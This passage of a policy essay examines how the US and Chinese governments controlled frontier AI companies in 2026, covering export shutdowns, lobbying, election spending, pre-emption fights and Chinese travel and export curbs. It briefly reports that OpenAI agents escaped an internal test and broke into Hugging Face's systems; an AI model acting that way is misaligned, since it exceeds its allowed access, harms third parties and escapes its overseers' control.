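- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, let it test the new safeguards, and share reports on threats before publishing them
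- set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it
- work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic presents these commitments partly as an extension of work it already did, so they may not all be concessions. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration had said on 2 June that early access was voluntary, but Anthropic promised to provide it four weeks later, after the administration had switched off the company's best products.

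Anthropic had some bargaining power too, because American institutions wanted Mythos 5 to protect their systems. The department restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, four days before it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. This sequence suggests that the department mainly wanted to choose who had a dangerous ability, rather than keep it out of circulation. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected to how the department had used its power.

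On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, without an export order, and called the arrangement a short-term step. In *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Kahn (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing regime for frontier models but does not want to admit it. Lutnick's statement when the controls ended supports this argument. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

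On 3 August 2026, five Democratic U.S. senators called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a framework in law. They argued that customers who cannot rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. But that rise reflects what investors expected, and 18 days is a short time for many companies to change suppliers.

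### Countries without a frontier developer

British, French and Japanese companies and government users lost both models without warning, although the order did not target their countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), from the University of Surrey, studies their position. Customers had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. Using the models through a large cloud provider did not help, since the order applied to Anthropic. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

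The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, while Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public supercomputer for AI, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states cannot realistically train frontier models of their own.

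They recommend cheaper forms of protection. For tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars, a state could run existing models on computers it controls and use them for sensitive government work. It should store the weights of an open-weight model locally, because a foreign government can block a download site as easily as an online service. Organisations that run critical services should have at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and practise switching between them. States should also negotiate guarantees, such as published criteria for restrictions, advance notice and exemptions for allies, and smaller states could share the cost of computing power. Countries that produce the models should keep access open for allied cyber defenders even when they restrict everyone else.

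An open-weight model would be a weaker substitute for some purposes. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, a simulated company network to break into. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its developer also recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a European state that relies on them as insurance still depends on China for the next version.

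Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that the June 2026 order was an aberration, but reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have seen it work. They also compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe eventually built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison is instructive, but a frontier model built this year may be out of date next year, while a navigation system built in 2016 is still useful. A European model would therefore need something like Galileo's budget repeatedly.

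The harm to other countries so far is easy to overstate. Axios reported that losing Mythos 5 weakened allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody has shown that an attack succeeded because a defender could not use the model. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and that a poor state should fix those first. Since June, however, dependent states have known that an American official can cut off their access in an afternoon.

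### Control without ownership

The June order fits a 2024 prediction called the soft-nationalisation thesis. Its proponents argued that the US government would probably not take over the AI companies in a new Manhattan Project. The largest are worth more than $1 trillion each, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, and a takeover would remove the competition that made them successful. The government would instead combine smaller measures to get what it needed, add more as its security worries grew, and fully nationalise the companies only as a last resort. It might demand early access to models, place permanent officials inside companies, require licences for large training runs, or decide which customers could use a model.

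Several of these predictions came true in June 2026, including early access and an approved list of customers. But the thesis covers so many measures that almost any new rule would seem to confirm it, and its proponents accept that regulation and nationalisation become hard to distinguish. The thesis would be more useful if it also covered when a government would relax its controls, as the Commerce Department did after 18 days.

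The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out more specific stages. The government first demands information, through reports and tests of models. It then requires its permission for some releases. Later it integrates the companies into its own operations, with classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. It considers taking ownership only if all this fails or after a crisis. The article lists four events that could speed up the process: a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability, an advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

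In practice the stages have not come in order. In June 2026 the government required permission for Fable 5 while early access was still voluntary, and Claude had been running on classified networks long before that. The article is more convincing on how control grows. Officials improvised a response in a few days, and the confusion over who had authority to stop a release then became an argument for giving the government clearer powers. The article also adds cloud providers to the usual contest between state and company. Frontier developers rely on a few of these providers, which can alert the government to a problem or, as Amazon apparently did, help to trigger a shutdown.

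Some politicians also want the government to own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies. Trump administration officials reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. It argues that officials would start to choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, and that companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians than into competing. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline fares and routes. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to improve the board, but Kahn concluded that it had to be abolished. R Street also worries about free speech, because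 a government with a say in an AI company could influence what millions of people read. It prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

The risk of political favour seems real, since the administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. But R Street's warnings about innovation are a weaker argument against all government control, because R Street accepts general regulation, and a clear law might restrict companies less than unexplained letters do. A public stake would add little to the government's power to stop a dangerous model, as the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic. It would give the public a share of the profits, but it might make officials slower to act, because the government would lose money each day a model was offline.

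## AI companies' efforts to shape US law and the pace of development

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline in an afternoon because it already had broad powers over exports. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on how companies should build and test AI models, so the companies can still try to influence any future rules. They can offer expertise that officials lack, pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, or appeal to the public.

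### Expertise

Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was also one of the few companies that could explain how to prevent another escape. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that after the incident OpenAI talked to Congress, the White House and several departments about how to assess the cybersecurity risks of its most advanced models.

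Companies sometimes ask for something in return for cooperating with the government. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to collaborate in exchange for relief from some regulation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Such an offer is worth less if officials can get the information without it. The main House bill on frontier models therefore focuses on published risk information, outside audits and incident reports.

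Trade groups offer economic expertise as well. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies in Washington, estimates that barring state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. A legislator who doubts that assumption has little reason to believe the rest of the estimate.

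### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. In their filings, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a higher total of $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under tax rules and the other two under the lobbying law.

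Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI's total for the first nine months was therefore about $3.75 million, less than the best AI researchers can earn in a year.

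Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but, as Exame notes, do not show whether it supported a bill or changed a decision. Anthropic's filings covered child safety online, chip exports and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). OpenAI's included copyright and protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information.

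In the elections, the group that wanted more regulation spent at least as much as its main opponent. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about election spending when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### The election money

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one for AI, started in August 2025. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 to support friendly candidates and oppose unfriendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future advocates light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million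 each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. That donation may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

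The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. He ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Leading the Future had shown other legislators that it could spend millions against them if they regulated AI.

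Leading the Future gained little in policy from Bores's defeat. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January 2027. The race also cost the group money. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Bores's defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety.

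In the November general election, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

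| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | light regulation and one national standard | stronger safeguards |
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Best-known success | defeat of Alex Bores | election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, authors of state AI laws |
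| Best-known failure | Darline Graham | Alex Bores |

Leading the Future's 41 winners are weak evidence of its power, because many of them held safe seats. A group that backed 48 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning would expect about 46 victories even if its money changed nothing. Leading the Future's money also did not reliably buy agreement. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

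Public First does not deserve much credit for the result either. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a national swing, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, as did Republicans backed by others. Scott Singer in Florida, for example, lost even though it spent more than $850,000 to help him. AI groups were also far from the largest spenders, since Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the elections.

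Voters' dislike of AI probably mattered more than either network. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The 56 per cent may be too high, because people tend to say an issue matters when a pollster asks about it directly. Days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) described polls in which voters did not yet rank AI among their main concerns. Still, voters also opposed data centres at the ballot box, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local measures.

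### The attempts to bar state AI laws

State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, by CCIA's count. Many technology companies would prefer a single federal rule that overrides (pre-empts) state laws. A company that sells the same model in all 50 states has a reasonable complaint if each state defines AI differently. But pre-emption can also be a way to avoid most regulation, if Congress bars the states from acting and then passes no rules of its own.

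In 2025 supporters of pre-emption put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In December President Trump pursued part of the same aim through an executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

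Industry groups have also opposed individual state laws, with mixed success.

| Measure | What the industry side sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | to keep it in the budget bill | the Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) | CCIA asked the governor for a veto | the governor signed it |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | xAI sued to overturn it | the state replaced it with a milder law |
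| FRONTIER Act in the House (2026) | a national standard instead of state rules | its sponsors are rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

Colorado is the industry's clearest success among these. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's 2024 AI law in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected and, in EPIC's view, drops many important safety and testing requirements. A lawsuit can put pressure on a state well before it is decided, especially if the federal government joins it. Colorado may also have had its own doubts about the old law, so the lawsuits may only partly explain the change.

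The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the ban of 2025. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. An early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced on 23 July applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and bars states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. On 19 November, two weeks after the election, Trahan published a summary that replaced this bar with a "floor", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

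In a panel debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that even three years without state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), answered that federal pre-emption of state laws was not an aim in itself and that companies needed a consistent national approach. All the speakers agreed that AI needed more oversight, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

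Opponents of regulation usually benefit when Congress cannot agree, because a bill needs both houses, the president's signature and, in most cases, 60 votes in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded his opponents of the 60-vote rule after the election. But the rule also hinders his own group, which needs Congress to pass a law if it wants to override the states. Until Congress does, Connecticut and New York remain free to regulate.

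### The appeals for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of four AI companies called for slower development. Amodei, a more powerful supporter, joined them on 12 September by publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which warned that people could lose control of AI and argued that companies should slow the development of new models. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also backed Amodei. On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council, the Associated Press reported.

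A company can slow down without the government's permission, but if Anthropic alone delayed its next model by six months, customers and researchers could move to OpenAI or Google, and the most dangerous models might appear just as soon. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet keep going because it cannot trust the others to do the same. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also break antitrust law, which may be one reason OpenAI has lobbied for protection for companies that share information. The chief executives therefore needed the government for the parts of the plan that would bind their rivals.

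President Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump knew Amodei's and Altman's views and rejected them, whereas Szilard's petition against using the atomic bomb never reached Truman.

On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI came to the White House to sign an accord on what Trump now called "super intelligence". They promised internal controls, oversight by their boards and outside audits, and said they would work to stop their systems from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force and does not address the pace of development. At the event he repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

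The auditors somewhat resemble the evaluators Amodei had proposed, but their task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This would cover an agent that escapes from a test, but not a model that does something dangerous exactly as designed. The companies also keep control over the standard, because they decide what each system is for. It is hard to say how much power over government policy the accord represents, because most of it consists of promises the companies could have made without the president.

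On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at its head. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, whose agency has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents
- Emil Michael, who led the Department of War's negotiations with Anthropic
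- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, who used to be a managing partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm.

The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due by about 1 February 2027. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, and how they could respond using existing powers. Clayton does not seem inclined to slow AI development. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

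The election has since given critics of the industry more influence in Congress than they have in the White House. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Many have promised to investigate AI companies, but they have not agreed on how to proceed. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Democrats would still need Republican votes in the Senate to pass most laws, which Trump could veto.

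Public opinion may help the campaign for a slower pace more than the chief executives did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes successful Democrats who campaigned against data centres in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin. But many voters were worried about electricity bills and jobs, and a Congress that responds to those concerns could restrict data centres without having any models tested for dangerous abilities.

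### Did they want safety or protection?

The people who understood AI best disagreed with one another, which weakens the reading that they warned the government and failed to persuade it. Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, but his company's president had helped found and fund a group that campaigned for light regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz, who also know the industry well, spent far more on elections than Amodei did. Trump could find experts who agreed with him, as Truman had in 1945.

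The other reading is that companies such as Anthropic want rules that protect their own position. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that suits it. The economic logic is sound, since an audit that costs $5 million is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. A general slowdown might also keep today's leading companies ahead, and companies that are legally allowed to coordinate on safety might be tempted to coordinate on prices too.

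The FRONTIER Act fits this theory poorly, because its threshold exempts nearly all start-ups and puts the costs on the largest developers. Anthropic also accepted the loss of its military business rather than drop two limits on Claude, while competitors took the contracts. That dispute was over a contract, not regulation, but it suggests that the company will sometimes give up revenue for its principles. It could still want both safer AI and an advantage over its rivals.

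A company's support for regulation proves little whether it is ahead or behind, since a company with a weaker model can use a pause to catch up. Support for a rule that would burden the company more than its competitors would be better evidence, as would the amendments it proposes in private. If a company calls for strict audits in public while its lobbyists ask for an exemption, Sacks's explanation becomes much more plausible. Historians would need drafts of the accord and the records of the Super Intelligence Force to test the claim that the experts failed. These could show whether the government adopted anything it had not already planned.

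The rewritten FRONTIER Act may provide an earlier test. With a federal floor, companies would have to meet national requirements and could still face stricter ones in New York or California. A company would have good reason to lobby for such a bill if it mainly wanted every frontier developer to meet a minimum standard, but little reason to support it if it mainly wanted to escape state laws.

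## China's government and its AI companies

American AI executives who disagree with their president can publish essays, fund election campaigns or sue. The Chinese government faces few legal limits in dealing with companies, as Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce firm Alibaba, found out in 2020. On 24 October he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks still thought like pawnbrokers, because they lent only against collateral, and that regulators were stifling innovation for fear of risk. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate that ran the payment app Alipay, was about to sell shares worth some $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history up to then. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

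The regulators also had an ordinary reason to worry about Ant. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left about 98 per cent of the money on the books of banks and other investors, who would bear most of the losses. But the regulators already knew this when they approved the sale, shortly before the speech. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. He mostly stayed out of public view. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School concludes that being prominent does little to protect a Chinese businessman.

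By 2025 economic growth had slowed and the government was courting entrepreneurs again. On 17 February, Xi Jinping met a group of them in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row, and Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with a cheap and capable AI model, also attended. That spring the legislature passed a Private Economy Promotion Law, which reaffirmed that private firms have a place in China's socialist market economy. The government had decided when Ma lost his public standing and when he regained it, but he did not regain control of Ant.

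### Instruments short of ownership

Bequelin describes a sharp divide between officials, who are "within the system", and entrepreneurs, who are outside it. But local officials need companies to provide growth and jobs, and companies need officials for licences, credit and warning of new rules. The government can therefore pressure an AI company in many ways without owning it.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, after receiving official approval.

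State investors can gain influence over a company for very little money. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Z.ai, another developer of frontier models, has taken money from several cities' investment funds. The Communist Party also has organisations inside large private firms, including Alibaba. Officials can make informal requests through these organisations, which leaves outsiders with little evidence of what they asked for.

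The state is also a large customer. Local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025. The Cairo Review reports that the commission in charge of the largest state-owned companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity, and that the current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services. A company that lost the government's favour could lose customers and computing capacity, though there is little public evidence that this has happened to a particular AI developer. There is clearer evidence of the government's control over imported chips, since in 2026 it held most of Nvidia's H200s at the border.

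In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly used its powers over data against DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading AI companies. On 10 September Anthropic had published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of using Claude without permission to improve their own models. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, had also passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek sent Claude more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures come from its own records.

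The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* attributes its account of the investigation that followed to unnamed people. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) reports that the regulator summoned all seven companies, then sent officials to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices to interview executives and staff. Chinese officials have publicly dismissed American complaints about copied models as an attempt to suppress China's AI industry, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026). The two responses are compatible because the regulator reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had reached an American company, which would be a problem for the Chinese state whether or not anyone had copied Claude.

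A month later the Chinese government defended DeepSeek. On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems because of the risk to sensitive data. The next day China's commerce ministry demanded that the US revoke the order, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

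### Limits on travel

OpenAI's employees could threaten to quit in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs. In China, the government has made it harder for leading AI researchers to take jobs abroad. In March 2025, it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

The restrictions became stricter in 2026. Bloomberg reported in May that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now needed official approval before any trip abroad. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relies on anonymous sources, and neither the two companies nor the industry ministry responded. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms. By this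 account, officials now also restrict people at private companies, chosen by how important their work is to the country. It is unclear how many people this covers. In September Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)).

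The restrictions that the government has officially confirmed are narrower than a requirement for every leading researcher to ask for permission. Rules that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July took effect on 15 September. They let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken the regulations on importing and exporting technology, or if officials think they endanger "industrial or technological security". But in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

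If Bloomberg's sources are right, the limits weaken researchers' bargaining position with the state more than with their employers. An engineer at Alibaba can still threaten to move to DeepSeek, but she may no longer be able to accept an offer from Meta. The limits may also backfire by prompting ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important. Others may decide not to return to China because the journey could be "one way", as the AI researcher Toby Walsh put it in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

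### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. Two months later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. In July Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of employees and moved to Singapore. It did not ask Chinese regulators for approval, according to unnamed sources in *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report published by Business Standard. The move let it avoid both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology abroad. In December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

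China's commerce ministry announced an investigation within days of Meta's deal to buy Manus. In March 2026 officials summoned Manus's two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and later barred them from leaving the country, according to five unnamed sources. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law". Decisions in such security reviews are final under Chinese law, so the companies could not challenge the prohibition in a Chinese court the way Anthropic challenged Hegseth's designation in San Francisco.

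At first the order looked hard to enforce because Manus was now a Singapore company, its staff had moved into Meta's offices there, and Meta had begun to use Manus's technology in its own products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that someone briefed on the commission's thinking told the Financial Times the order was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit with Trump. But Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data ties with Manus (Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus told users it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

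China could not cancel a company's registration in Singapore, but both founders were reportedly in China, and Meta earns a great deal from Chinese advertisers. Either fact might explain why Meta gave in, although there is no public evidence that officials threatened its advertising business. Manus's engineers had worked at Meta for months, and the order could not undo whatever they had taught their colleagues there.

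The government has since begun to turn this improvised response into a general rule. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and it required companies to start registering such exports immediately, before the list takes effect. Companies must also register transfers of control over a technology from a Chinese owner to a foreign one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that these measures effectively codify the Manus case and that a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters.

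Under the proposal, a developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models that had reached it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ calculations in training | none; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) | four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max |
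| among the world's top ten in performance, use, safety or another measure | unclear, because rankings disagree |

The second threshold will probably matter most in the near future. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### Do the companies influence policy?

According to an article in the Cairo Review, Beijing steers its AI companies instead of seizing them because a takeover would undermine the innovation it wants from them. The government has the authority to take over a company such as DeepSeek, but it cannot order researchers to have good ideas. The best developers need elite engineers, contact with foreign research, paying customers and room to experiment. A nationalised company might lose its best people, spend its time reporting to officials and fall behind even with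 all the compute it wanted. The government therefore tries to steer private companies through state computing centres, standards, purchasing and evaluations. The main risk for China, according to the article, is that the government will gradually steer them too much.

This is a good explanation of why Chinese companies remain private, and it resembles the trade-off between competence and control that Johansen and Kruck found in the American military. But a government can leave engineers free to design a model without letting their employer influence policy. To find out whether the companies have that influence, we need to examine decisions on which they and the government wanted different things.

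The proposed export rules are the best evidence that Chinese AI companies have some influence over the government. Many Chinese developers attract foreign users by publishing their models' weights, and the draft largely protects this practice. It excludes technology that is already public and would grant automatic licences for open releases. Companies could also keep selling access to their models over the internet without an export licence. The commerce ministry told journalists that it had listened fully to the main companies before publishing the draft (IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026)). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release and overseas use, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026)).

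The ministry's claim about consultation is plausible, since the exemptions closely match how these companies do business abroad. But the government has its own reasons to support open release. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models rely less on American ones, and the Fable 5 shutdown made Chinese weights more attractive. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presents open-source development as official policy. If the government would probably have exempted open releases anyway, the companies had little power in Dahl's sense. Even with automatic licences, the state would learn of each release in advance and could later make approval less automatic. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign businesses can no longer be sure of getting future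 models.

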